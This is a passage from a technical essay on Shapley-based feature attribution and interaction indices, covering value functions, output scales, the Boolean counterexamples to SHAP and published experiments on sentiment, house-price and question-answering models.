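For the product, the first input's curve is $\tfrac12(x_1 - \tfrac12)$ and the pair's surface is $(x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12)$. At $(1,1)$ each equals ¼. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows that a component's value at the case being explained is the Möbius term of the corresponding value function. It also proves that when the inputs are independent and the function is linear in each input separately, averaging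 gives the same components as a single baseline at the means. This is why the averaged result matches the second row of the table.

The match no longer holds when the inputs are correlated. If the analyst draws absent inputs together from the data, their covariance $\sigma_{12}$ enters $v(\emptyset)$. The interaction becomes $\tfrac14 + \sigma_{12}$ and each main effect becomes $\tfrac14 - \sigma_{12}$. For two identical inputs that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the covariance is ¼, so the main effects are zero and the interaction accounts for the whole change, which is now ½.

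### An interaction in a sum

Under the conditional value function, correlation can create an interaction even in a sum, as the earlier example with normal inputs showed. In the extreme case, the two inputs are always identical, so each determines the other. If both have a mean of zero and $f = x_1 + x_2$, then at $(1,1)$ the conditional value with one input present is 2, while the interventional value is 1.

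| Value function | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ | $v(12)$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

An order-1 report would not show the difference, because each input's share is 1 in both rows. At order 2, the conditional report has main effects of 2 each and an interaction of −2, while the interventional report has main effects of 1 each and no interaction. The −2 measures overlapping information, not how the model combines its inputs, since the model only adds them.

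Enouen and Liu, who favour the conditional value function, classify an interaction by the covariance between its component and the full output. They call the interaction a synergy if the covariance is positive and a redundancy if it is negative. Their example of redundancy is a forest cover dataset in which altitude and soil type are correlated and both help to predict the tree species. An additive model reached 72.4% accuracy on this data, and a model with low-order interactions reached 82.2%. The gap suggests something beyond redundancy, because an additive model can represent a sum of correlated inputs.

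### The case for each value function

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and interventional value functions a "catch-22". Supporters of conditional functions want to detect indirect influence. If a lender's model uses postcode and postcode predicts race, they want race to receive some credit even if the model never sees it directly. Kumar and colleagues attribute this position to Adler and colleagues, who measure an input's information by how well the other inputs predict it. Merrick and Taly consider it a paradox that an input can receive credit when changing it never changes the output. Interventional methods always give such an input zero credit.

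A practical objection to interventional methods is that they run the model on combinations of values that may never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of two independent normal inputs and a third computed as their product, $x_3 = x_1x_2$. Replacing the third input alone produces a case that violates this equation, and the model was not trained on such cases.

To extend the example to interactions, suppose one model outputs $x_3$ and another outputs $x_1x_2$. The two models agree on every real case. At $(1,1,1)$, the interventional value function gives the first model a main effect of 1 and no interaction, and the second an interaction of 1 and no main effects. The conditional value function gives both models the same effects, with 1 for the third input, 1 for the pair of the first two and −1 for the trio. The interventional interaction therefore depends on behaviour that cannot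 be observed on real cases. A developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP uses, which makes the explanation look fair.

Critics of conditional methods object that they need a second model to describe how the inputs relate to each other in every possible subset. The result also depends on which inputs the analyst lists. Suppose a model computes $x_A x_B$ from independent inputs with a mean of zero. At $(1,1)$, $A$ and $B$ each get a share of ½. If the analyst adds an exact copy of $B$ to the list, the share of $A$ rises to ⅔, and $B$ and its copy get ⅙ each. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of effectively the same function could therefore differ, for example if the copy is a harmless-looking stand-in for a sensitive input.

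The interventional version is better for checking whether a model combines its inputs, because it never finds an interaction in a sum. The conditional version is more suitable for asking what a group of inputs reveals about the prediction in the population. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses the established labels "true to the model" and "true to the data" for these two aims. The label "true to the model" needs some caution when inputs are strongly correlated, as the example with the engineered input shows.

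In practice, the software often determines how absent inputs are handled. Kumar and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations, but that Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP algorithm samples absent inputs as if they were independent of the present ones. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), Tree SHAP has an interventional version and one that follows the paths in the trees, and recent releases default to the interventional one. The paper reports finding no earlier method that combines a conditional value function with valid large-sample confidence intervals. Such a method is difficult because the analyst has to estimate a conditional distribution for every subset of inputs, while simpler measures need only a single regression.

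### A third decomposition and two common frameworks

Giles Hooker proposed a generalized functional ANOVA in 2007 that uses the correlations in the data without turning a sum into an interaction. It requires each interaction component to be uncorrelated with every function that uses only some of its inputs. A pair's component then contains only what no sum of single-input curves can reproduce. For $x_1 + x_2$, this component is zero as long as the inputs are not perfectly correlated. If the inputs are identical, the decomposition is not unique, because the analyst can move any part of the sum from one input's curve to the other's.

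These components are hard to compute in general. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) covers categorical inputs and calculates Shapley values from the components, using them as Möbius terms. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compares estimated main effects with SHAP explanations on several datasets and finds strong overall agreement. This agreement is reassuring about single inputs but is little evidence about interactions, since the shares in the sum of identical inputs also agreed while the interactions were −2 and 0.

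Other recent work classifies existing methods within common frameworks. Fumagalli and colleagues classify an explanation by how much it uses the data distribution, from a single baseline through the interventional average to the conditional one, and by how much of the larger interactions each number includes. Gevaert and Saeys use three choices: the behaviour to explain, such as one prediction or the loss over a dataset; the way to decompose the model; and the weights that combine the resulting terms into a report. Both frameworks can show whether two methods differ in their value function or in their treatment of interactions, but neither determines which value function an analyst should use.

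### Probabilities, logits and hazards

The output scale can create an interaction even when the baseline and the data stay the same. Let $f = \exp(x_1 + x_2)$, with $(1,1)$ as the case and zero as the baseline. The four outputs are $1$, $e$, $e$ and $e^2$, so

$$m(12) = e^2 - 2e + 1 = (e-1)^2 \approx 2.95,$$

out of a total change of $e^2 - 1 \approx 6.39$. On the log scale the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the interaction is zero. The interaction's portion of the total grows with the size of the effects. If each input adds $a$ on the log scale, the portion is $(e^a - 1)/(e^a + 1)$, which is 5% for $a = 0.1$, 46% for $a = 1$ and 91% for $a = 3$.

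The same question arises with classifiers, because most compute a score called a logit and convert it into a probability. Suppose each of two inputs adds 2 to the logit, with no interaction on that scale. The next table shows the effects on the probability from three starting points.

| Baseline logit | Baseline probability | Final probability | Each main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
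| −4 | 0.02 | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.28 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | +0.38 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | +0.38 | −0.28 |

The interaction is positive where the probability curve gets steeper and negative where it levels off. A reader could conclude from the first row that the two inputs reinforce each other, and from the third that they are partly redundant, even though the model adds the same amounts to the logit in each case. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a probability as their example of a model output, while Sarpong and Commey define the output of a multi-class model as the logit. The same classifier could therefore have different interaction budgets under the two conventions.

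Langbein and colleagues prove a similar result for the Cox model, which is standard in medical statistics. It predicts the hazard, the rate at which an event such as death occurs among people who have survived so far. In the standard Cox model, the inputs' effects add up on the log-hazard scale. For independent inputs, however, the hazard and the survival probability both contain interactions.

Suppose two risk factors each double the hazard. Relative to a patient with neither, the hazard is 2 with one factor and 4 with both, which gives an interaction of $4 - 2 - 2 + 1 = 1$. The interaction in survival changes over time. When 90.5% of patients with neither factor are alive, survival is 81.9% with one factor and 67.0% with both, so the interaction is about −6 percentage points. Later, when 36.8% of patients with neither factor are alive, survival is 13.5% with one factor and 1.8% with both,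 so the interaction is about +12 points. The sign reverses even though each factor's effect on the log-hazard stays constant.

A doctor who wants to tell a patient how many percentage points two treatments together add to the chance of survival needs to work on the probability scale and include the interaction on that scale. The log-hazard or logit scale is more useful for checking whether the model has learned a special rule for the two treatments together.

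Some interactions remain under every increasing transformation of the output. In a model without interactions, an input changes the output by the same amount whether or not the other input is present. An increasing transformation preserves the direction of every change, so it cannot remove the interaction when an input raises the output in one context and lowers it in another. The negation in "not good" is an interaction of this kind. The product $x_1x_2$ with a baseline of zero also keeps its interaction. Its outputs are 0 for three subsets and 1 for the fourth, so the interaction equals the whole change in output on every increasing scale. Moving the baseline to $(1,0)$ still removes it.

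### What a report should disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions, which they say is not an agreed standard in the field. Three items cover the choices that changed the interactions above. Under these items, authors should state the exact output they are explaining, including whether it is a logit, a probability or a loss, and name the baseline or reference distribution and the value function.

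The other items include the definition and grouping of the inputs, the path or sampling design, the axioms the method satisfies, and the approximation error with its random seeds. Authors should also report at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and a sanity check, such as whether the attributions change when the model's weights are randomized. The last item is a list of the known failure modes that apply.

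A sample report for a credit model describes the setup briefly: the output is the probability of default, the reference distribution consists of 1,000 training records, and the method is interventional Tree SHAP. These three choices determine the model's value function and therefore every Möbius term. The report also includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

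However, the checklist has no item for interactions. A study could meet all ten requirements with one share per input, without showing how much of the total came from joint effects. To interpret an interaction budget, readers would also need to know the order of explanation and the index used.

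## When a separate interaction budget changes which inputs matter

People often use an attribution to rank inputs, and the ranking can depend on whether interactions have numbers of their own. Take the model

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_2x_3$$

at $(1,1,1)$, with a baseline of zero. The output rises from 0 to 9. The non-zero Möbius terms are 3 for input 1, 2 for input 2 and 4 for the pair 23. No interaction is larger than a pair, so the Shapley-Taylor index, Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values all give the same report at order 2.

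| Input | Main effect | Share | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum | 5 | 9 | 13 |

Input 1 ranks first by main effect, second by share and last by removal effect. Its value is 3 on all three measures, so its rank changes only because the other inputs' values change.

No division of the joint term between inputs 2 and 3, equal or not, puts input 1 strictly first. If input 2 gets a fraction $t$ of the term and input 3 gets the rest, the three inputs' shares are $3$, $2 + 4t$ and $4 - 4t$. The shares of inputs 2 and 3 always add up to 6, so at least one of them is 3 or more. All three inputs tie at $t = \tfrac14$, input 3 leads below that value, and input 2 leads above it. An analyst who separates the interaction and then reads only the main effects will still pick input 1, because the main effects leave out the largest number in the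 report, the 4 that belongs to inputs 2 and 3 jointly.

### What equal division can reorder

In a model with no interactions larger than pairs, an input's share is its main effect plus half of each of its pair terms. Subtracting the share of $j$ from the share of $i$ gives

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = m(i) - m(j) + \frac12 \sum_{k \ne i,j} \big[m(ik) - m(jk)\big].$$

The formula has no $m(ij)$ term because each of the two inputs gets half of it. Equal division can therefore reorder two inputs only through their interactions with third inputs, not through the interaction they share. For inputs 1 and 2 above, the formula gives $1 + \tfrac12(0 - 4) = -1$, and the reversal comes entirely from input 3. Inputs 2 and 3 differ by 2 in both main effects and shares.

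Larger interactions behave the same way. Any term that contains both inputs gives them equal amounts and drops out of the difference.

The shared interaction does change the gap between the two inputs' fractions of the total. In $2x_2 + 4x_2x_3$, input 2 has the only main effect but receives only two thirds of the total. If the interaction coefficient is 40 instead of 4, the shares are 22 and 20, or 52% and 48%. Input 2 still ranks first, but few readers would consider the difference important.

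There is also an exception when inputs are ranked by absolute size. In "not good", the main effects are 0 for "not" and +3 for "good", and the shares are −2.5 and +0.5. The difference is 3 in both cases, as the formula implies, but "not" now has the larger absolute value.

So the size of the interaction budget is a poor guide to whether the ranking will change. In $x_1 + 2x_2 + 100x_1x_2$, the budget is 97% of the total, but dividing it between the inputs leaves their order the same. In $3x_1 + 2.9x_2 + 0.4x_2x_3$, the budget is only 6% of the total, but dividing it gives $x_1$ a share of 3 and $x_2$ a share of 3.1, which reverses their order.

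Removal effects follow the same formula without the factor of ½, since removing an input takes away the whole of each pair term. In a model with only pairwise interactions, the share is therefore halfway between what an input does alone and what its removal costs:

$$\phi_i = \tfrac12\big[v(i) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(N) - v(N \setminus i)\big].$$

If no interaction involves more than two inputs, each input's share is the average of its solo effect and its removal effect. So if both effects rank two inputs the same way, the shares must rank them that way too. Calculating these averages for ten inputs takes 22 runs of the model instead of 1,024. The method fails when larger interactions are present. In the three-way product, it gives each input ½, while the true share is ⅓. The averages then usually fail to add up to the total, which is a useful warning, although larger interactions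 of opposite sign can cancel in the sum.

The two halves of the formula roughly correspond to sufficiency (how much the input achieves by itself) and necessity (how much is lost without it). *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) combines these two aims in a method for choosing a set of inputs, and proves that the method is equivalent to maximizing a lower bound on a Shapley value.

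### Rankings that survive every division

In the example, the earlier bounds for non-negative divisions fix input 1's share at 3, limit input 2's share to between 2 and 6, and limit input 3's share to between 0 and 4. Every pair of ranges overlaps.

Input $i$ stays above input $j$ under every such division exactly when the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's:

$$m(i) + \sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T| \ge 2}} \min\big(m(T), 0\big) \;>\; m(j) + \sum_{\substack{T \ni j \\ |T| \ge 2}} \max\big(m(T), 0\big).$$

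This condition is sufficient. It is also necessary, because a single division can give $j$ its largest possible attribution and $i$ its smallest. That division assigns $j$ all of its positive terms and none of its negative ones, and assigns $i$ all of its negative terms and none of its positive ones. A term that contains both inputs goes to $j$ if it is positive and to $i$ if it is negative, so the two assignments never conflict.

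If the 4 in the example is replaced with a positive coefficient $c$, the ranking depends on the size of $c$. When $c$ is below 1, every division ranks the inputs 1, 2, 3. Between 1 and 2, equal division still gives this order, but giving the whole joint term to input 2 does not. Between 2 and 4, equal division puts input 2 first, while some other divisions put input 1 first. When $c$ is 4 or more, no division puts input 1 strictly first.

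In some models, the test is too strict to be useful. Suppose any one of ten inputs is enough to produce an output of 1. Each input then belongs to 255 joint terms of +1 and 256 of −1, so its share could lie anywhere between −255 and 256, even though the model's output changes by only 1. An analyst who accepts only divisions based on orders of arrival gets a range of 0 to 1 for each input, which is more sensible but still does not rank the inputs.

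### When shares cancel to zero

A share of zero can belong to an input that matters a good deal. The model

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

outputs 1 when exactly one input is present. At $(1,1)$ its output is 0, the same as at the baseline. Each input has a main effect of 1 and loses half of the joint term of −2, so both shares are 0. Yet removing either input changes the output from 0 to 1. An order-2 report of 1, 1 and −2 makes this clear. An order-1 report would be identical to that of a model which ignores both inputs.

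Interactions can cancel each other too, so it helps to distinguish two totals:

$$\text{net} = \sum_{|T| \ge 2} m(T), \qquad \text{gross} = \sum_{|T| \ge 2} |m(T)|.$$

The interaction budget is a net figure. For $x_1(x_2 - x_3)$ at $(1,1,1)$, the interaction term is +1 for inputs 1 and 2 and −1 for inputs 1 and 3, so the net interaction is 0 and the gross interaction is 2. Input 1 has a main effect, share and removal effect of 0, but it still adds 1 to the output when input 2 is present and input 3 is absent. A single total for the interaction budget would also be 0, so the analyst has to list the pairs to show this effect.

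Gross interaction can show that cancellation has taken place, but it is not a sensible denominator for percentages because it can be far larger than the total change. In the model where any one of ten inputs is enough, gross interaction is 1,013, while net interaction is −9 and the total change is 1. Errors in estimated terms also inflate gross interaction, because it adds absolute values, so positive and negative errors cannot offset each other.

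### The Boolean counterexamples

The best-known criticism of Shapley-based explanations uses small models in which such cancellations occur. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presented functions in which an input irrelevant to a prediction has a non-zero share, or a relevant input has a share of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) then proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that such functions exist for arbitrarily large numbers of inputs.

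Huang and Marques-Silva take their definition of "playing a part" from logic. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the others take. It is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant input is also never needed to change the prediction. They define the value function as the average output over all values of the absent inputs, with every combination equally likely.

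One of their functions is a switch that outputs $x_1$ when $x_3 = 0$ and $x_2$ when $x_3 = 1$. At $(1,1,1)$ the output is 1, and the minimal sufficient sets are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, so all three inputs are relevant. Their shares are 0.125, 0.375 and 0. Input 3's share is zero because it has no main effect and its Möbius interaction terms, −¼ with input 1 and +¼ with input 2, cancel. The terms have opposite signs because knowing that $x_3 = 1$ makes input 1 less informative and input 2 more informative by the same amount.

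Another function outputs $x_1$ when $x_3 = 1$. When $x_3 = 0$, it outputs 1 only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. At $(0,0,1)$ the output is 0. Since $x_1 = 0$ guarantees this by itself, inputs 2 and 3 are irrelevant, but input 3 still has a share of 0.083. A third function, with four inputs, outputs 1 when $x_4 = 1$ and exactly one of the other three inputs is 0. At $(1,1,1,1)$ it outputs 0 and input 4 is irrelevant, but input 4's share of 0.17 is the largest of the four in absolute size.

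A regression example needs only two inputs. In Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, the model outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs −½ or 3/2, depending on $x_2$. At $(1,1)$ the averages are

$$v(\emptyset) = \tfrac34, \quad v(1) = 1, \quad v(2) = \tfrac54, \quad v(12) = 1.$$

Input 1 fixes the output by itself but has a share of 0, while the irrelevant input 2 has a share of ¼.

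Huang and Marques-Silva prove lower bounds on the number of such cases and describe these bounds as fairly loose. For irrelevant inputs with non-zero shares, the bound is roughly 250 of the 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs. The examples are therefore not isolated, but the bound does not establish how often they occur among Boolean functions or in trained models.

### Would separate interactions repair them?

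The table shows the measures from the start of this section for the disputed inputs. An input's main effect here is its effect alone, as in the Shapley-Taylor index.

| Model and input | Relevant? | Share | Main effect | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, input 3 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-input function, input 3 | no | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Four-input function, input 4 | no | 0.172 | 0.188 | 0 |
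| Regression, input 1 | yes | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Regression, input 2 | no | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

Reporting interactions separately helps with the relevant inputs by revealing a main effect in the regression model and, for the switch, two pair terms that a careful reader would notice. It does not help with the irrelevant inputs, whose main effects are larger than their shares. Faith-Shap does no better on the three-input function, where it gives input 3 a main effect of about 0.146. In the regression model, input 2 must still rank above input 1 after the separation, because the only interaction is the one they share.

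The removal effect is always zero for an irrelevant input, because any input that can change the prediction when changed alone is relevant by definition. But it is also zero for input 3 of the switch, which is relevant, so the removal effect meets only half of the requirement.

Much of the dispute is about the word "influence". Huang and Marques-Silva quote an early paper on Shapley explanations, in which an input with "no influence on the prediction" is supposed to get a contribution of 0. The dummy axiom guarantees this only for an input that never changes the value function. Input 3 of the three-input function does change it. Learning that $x_3 = 1$ raises the average output from 3/8 to ½, because input 3 matters in cases where $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The value 0.125 is correct for someone who wants to know how the average prediction moves as information arrives, but it misleads someone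 who wants to know what determined this particular prediction, and no way of dividing or separating the interactions will fix that.

### Replies and a different value function

The *Refutation* paper says that NeurIPS rejected it in 2023 and refers readers to the public reviews. Some of the criticism was about the choice of examples. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) concedes that the early examples might have come from a small set of possible cases, and that they treat classes as numbers. In a follow-up, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) added classifiers with non-Boolean inputs and more than two classes. Létoffé and colleagues also give a continuous model, with a limit on how fast its output can change, in which the input that fixes the output again has a share of 0.

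Others responded by proposing new scores, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) lists several by Yu and colleagues and by Biradar and colleagues. SHAP users have defended the method by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness" and the more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. Létoffé and colleagues quote this defence and answer that popularity cannot establish rigor. That is fair, but the users also mention scientific discoveries, and a list of counterexamples does not show that those discoveries were wrong.

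The critics themselves have since changed their diagnosis. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, blame the value function and not the Shapley value. *The Explanation Game* (2025) still holds that people should give up existing SHAP scores where rigor is paramount, but it keeps the Shapley value and redefines the game. The new value function is

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

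Adding an irrelevant input never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so its share is 0. Adding a relevant input does so at least once, and adding an input never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so a relevant input's share is positive. The shares are now ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙ for the switch, and 1 and 0 for the regression model.

This repairs the examples, but the shares now divide a 1 that represents "the prediction is guaranteed", so they no longer explain where an applicant's 40 points came from. With numerical outputs, the analyst must also decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same. Let each input of $3x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_2x_3$ be 0 or 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference from 9 that still counts as the same output.

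| $\delta$ | Minimal sufficient sets | Shares of inputs 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| 3 | 23 | 0, ½, ½ |
| 4 | 12 and 23 | ⅙, ⅔, ⅙ |
| 6 | 1 and 23 | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ |

Input 1 is irrelevant at a tolerance of 3 and the most important input at a tolerance of 6.

Reporting interactions separately undoes the repair that the new value function makes. For the four-input function, a set is sufficient only if it contains inputs 1, 2 and 3, so $v_a$ is the three-way product with a fourth input that has no effect. The shares are ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and 0, as the critics want. But an order-2 Shapley-Taylor report would give all four inputs a main effect of 0 and assign the whole total to pairs, so someone who looked for relevant inputs among the main effects would find none.

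Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from their tool, nuSHAP, with those from SHAP on eleven datasets. On a measure of overlap between the top five inputs, which runs from 0 to 1, the average ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on the iris data. They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which seems too strong for the iris result, although that dataset has only four inputs, so any two rankings of them will overlap. One would expect low overlap from tools designed to answer different questions, and it does not show which of them is wrong.

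### "This input accounts for 40%"

Shares add up to the total, but expressing them as percentages of it makes sense only if they all have the same sign. In the credit example that opened the discussion of additive attributions, income contributed +50 points to a 40-point difference, which is 125% of the total, and the missed payment contributed −62.5%.

Even then, the reading can be wrong, because equal shares can hide different removal effects, as in the three earlier models with shares of ½ and ½. At $(1,1,1)$, with a baseline of zero, input 1 gets 40% of the total change in both $8x_1x_2 + 2x_3$ and $8x_1 + 8x_2 - 8x_1x_2 + 2x_3$. A reader will probably expect removing input 1 to eliminate 40% of the change, but it eliminates 80% in the first model and none in the second.

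The percentage that a pair of inputs "accounts for" can mean two things. In $3x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_2x_3$, the interaction between inputs 2 and 3 is 44% of the total, but the pair as a group produces 67%, because the group's output includes the main effect of input 2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call these the marginal and the total interaction of a group, respectively. Both figures depend on the baseline.

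People can draw the wrong conclusion about what to do from a correct percentage. Kumar and colleagues give a model with a single input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0. A person with $x = 1$ gets 2, and the input accounts for 100% of the difference from the average. She might conclude that raising $x$ further would raise her score, but 2 is the maximum. A separate interaction budget would not have prevented this mistake, because a model with one input has no interactions. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents, yet used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment.

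### Which number for which decision

For most practical decisions, the relevant number is a direct comparison between two outputs.

| Decision | Number to use | In $3x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Return one input to its reference value | removal effect | 3, 6, 4 |
| Add one input to the reference case | solo effect | 3, 2, 0 |
| Return inputs 2 and 3 together | $v(N) - v(1)$ | 6 |
| Divide the 9 among the inputs | shares, under a stated rule | 3, 4, 2 |

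An engineer who must switch off one input loses the least output by choosing input 1. If she starts with every input off and can switch on only one, input 1 is again the best choice, because it has the largest main effect. The shares rank it second, so they don't identify the best choice in either case. If she switches off inputs 2 and 3 together, the loss is 6, although their removal effects add up to 10, because both removal effects include the same joint term, which can be lost only once.

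The applicant who can pay off a debt needs the model's output for her actual case with the debt paid off, because the new value may not be the reference value. Even when it is, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the effect of the change is only one of the many contributions that a Shapley share averages. She can get that output by running the model once more, without any attribution.

Only the division of credit requires a rule for the joint term. Someone splitting a payment of 9 among the suppliers of inputs 1, 2 and 3 must divide the joint term of 4 between two of them. The supplier of input 1 gets 3 under any division. The other two share 6, and the model's outputs establish only that the supplier of input 2 should get at least 2 of it. They could divide the remaining 4 equally or negotiate, and if a report lists the 4 separately, they can at least see how much is left to divide.

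## Results on trained models

An analyst can read the joint term directly from a formula such as $3x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_2x_3$, but has to estimate it in a trained network, where it may or may not be large enough to change the ranking of the inputs. Most published experiments either identify striking pairs of inputs or measure how much computation it takes to estimate their scores. Few provide direct evidence of whether someone who saw only the shares would have reached a different conclusion.

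### Sentiment, house prices and reading comprehension

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the Shapley-Taylor index at order 2 to three models. The first was a convolutional network that scores film reviews for sentiment. They ran the index on a hundred test reviews and published five pairs they found interesting. In the clearest one, the negation in "won't be disappointed" accounts for 0.778 of the total change in output.

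In another pair, the opening words "A crisp", the interaction is 0.48 of the total, while the main effect of "A" is almost zero. Half of this interaction, or 0.24 of the total, goes into the Shapley share of "A". Someone who read only the shares could conclude that the network treats an article as evidence of a good film, whereas the order-2 report connects the effect to "crisp". Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the interaction to the position of "crisp" at the start of the review. But replacing "A" with a zero vector doesn't move "crisp", so the result shows only that the network responds to the two words together.

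The remaining pairs have interactions of 0.1, −0.224 and −0.545. The interaction of −0.224 has the opposite sign to the main effects of its two words, so their effects overlap. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this complementarity, but in their house-price model they call the same pattern substitution, which is the usual name.

Five selected pairs cannot show how often interactions matter across the hundred reviews. In the two text tasks, Dhamdhere and colleagues also looked for interactions only among a few words that Integrated Gradients had identified as influential. "A" was included despite its tiny main effect, presumably because its Integrated Gradients share contained part of its interaction with "crisp". This filter would probably drop a word whose effects cancel to give a share of zero, although reporting interactions separately helps most for such words.

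The house-price model needed no filter because its 13 inputs have only 8,192 subsets. It was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Dhamdhere and colleagues trained it on 385 of the 506 records in a Boston dataset and replaced absent inputs with their training averages. Most of the influential pairs were substitutes. For example, when the predicted price was below average, the main effects were negative and the pair values were positive.

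Suppose each of two inputs lowers a price by 4 on its own and the two together lower it by 5. The joint term is +3, and splitting it equally gives each input a share of −2.5. With both inputs present, returning one to its average raises the price by only 1, so the main effects of −4 overstate the effect of changing one input, and the shares overstate it by less. A third input that lowers the price by 3 without interacting ranks below the other two by main effect but above them by share. The published results do not compare rankings by main effect and by share, so they do not show whether any ranking of the house-price inputs changed.

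Dhamdhere and colleagues suspect that correlations among the inputs cause the pattern. Correlation alone cannot cause it here, because replacing absent inputs with fixed averages gives no interaction in a model that only adds its inputs. The forest must therefore respond less to the second bad sign than to the first, possibly because it predicts averages of prices in its training data and so cannot predict below the lowest of those prices.

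The third model, QANet, answers questions by marking a passage in a paragraph. Earlier analyses had checked whether the model ignored important words in the question, but had not identified which words in the paragraph it matched them with. The pair values show these matches. In one example, the model matched "percentage" in the question with "percent" in the paragraph, and in another, it matched "total touchdowns" in the question with the same phrase in the paragraph.

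No list of shares can contain this information. Let inputs 1 and 2 be words in a question and inputs 3 and 4 words in a paragraph, and compare two models at $(1,1,1,1)$:

$$x_1x_3 + x_2x_4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_1x_4 + x_2x_3.$$

In both models, every input has a share of ½ and every removal effect is 1, but the two models match the words differently. Of the three applications, reading comprehension is the strongest case for reporting interactions separately, because the pairs show how the words are matched, which no ranking of single words could show.

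### "Never forgot"

Tsai and colleagues used a BERT language model that takes the first two sentences of a film review and predicts the probability that the review is positive. It was right on 82% of the test reviews. They sampled 4,000 subsets of words for each review and fitted Faith-Shap at order 2 with a lasso, a regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets many small ones to zero.

The most striking pair is "Never forgot", with an interaction of +0.818, although each word alone has a negative score. This number is in units of probability, while the 0.778 for "won't be disappointed" is a fraction of a total, so they are not directly comparable. Other pairs include "only good" at −0.375, "appalling waste" at +0.357 and "blown away" at +0.283.

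The output scale could explain some of these values. Two negative words whose effects add on the logit scale can have a positive interaction in probability, because the probability curve levels off near zero. "Appalling waste" may be an example. "Never forgot" is harder to explain this way if the two words together raise the probability but each alone lowers it.

For "Never forgot", the main effects are misleading on their own once the interaction is separated out. Both are negative, although the phrase strongly supports the positive prediction. Dividing the interaction equally would add 0.409 to each word's share, which might or might not make the shares positive. A reader of the order-2 report has to look at the pair's interaction to avoid the wrong conclusion, and a reader of the shares would not see the reversal.

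On these reviews, Tsai and colleagues also found that Faith-Shap, the Shapley-Taylor index and the Shapley interaction index picked out similar interactions, but they judged that only Faith-Shap found meaningful single words. They call the Shapley-Taylor main effects trivial, because each compares a one-word text with an empty one. On real text, the choice of index seems to have mattered more for the main effects than for the leading pairs. But Tsai and colleagues decided for themselves which words were meaningful, without an independent list of words that should have scored highly. Integrated Hessians gave higher values to BERT's punctuation marks and to the words' interactions with themselves.

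### The cost of estimating a pair

The number of model runs limits what an analyst can report. Tsai and colleagues counted the runs needed to bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001. They used 50 film reviews of 15 words each and a model of bank customers with 17 inputs. Covering every subset of inputs takes 32,768 model outputs for a review and 131,072 for a customer.

| Index and method of estimation | Film reviews | Bank customers |
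|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap, lasso regression | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor, random orderings | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction index, random orderings | 3,960 | 10,422 |

Faith-Shap needed between a third and a twelfth of the runs. But each row of the table pairs a different index with its own estimation method, and Tsai and colleagues compared each estimate with the exact values of its own index. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the reduction in runs is due to Faith-Shap itself and how much is due to regression.

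The fixed error threshold is also a problem because the indices differ in size. In a ten-way product, each pair scores 0.111 under the Shapley interaction index, 0.055 under Faith-Shap and 0.022 under the Shapley-Taylor index. An estimator that returned zero for every pair would have squared errors of 0.0123, 0.0030 and 0.0005, so it would pass the test for the Shapley-Taylor index without any information about the model. The comparison also leaves out main effects, which require only one run per input plus one for the baseline under the Shapley-Taylor index.

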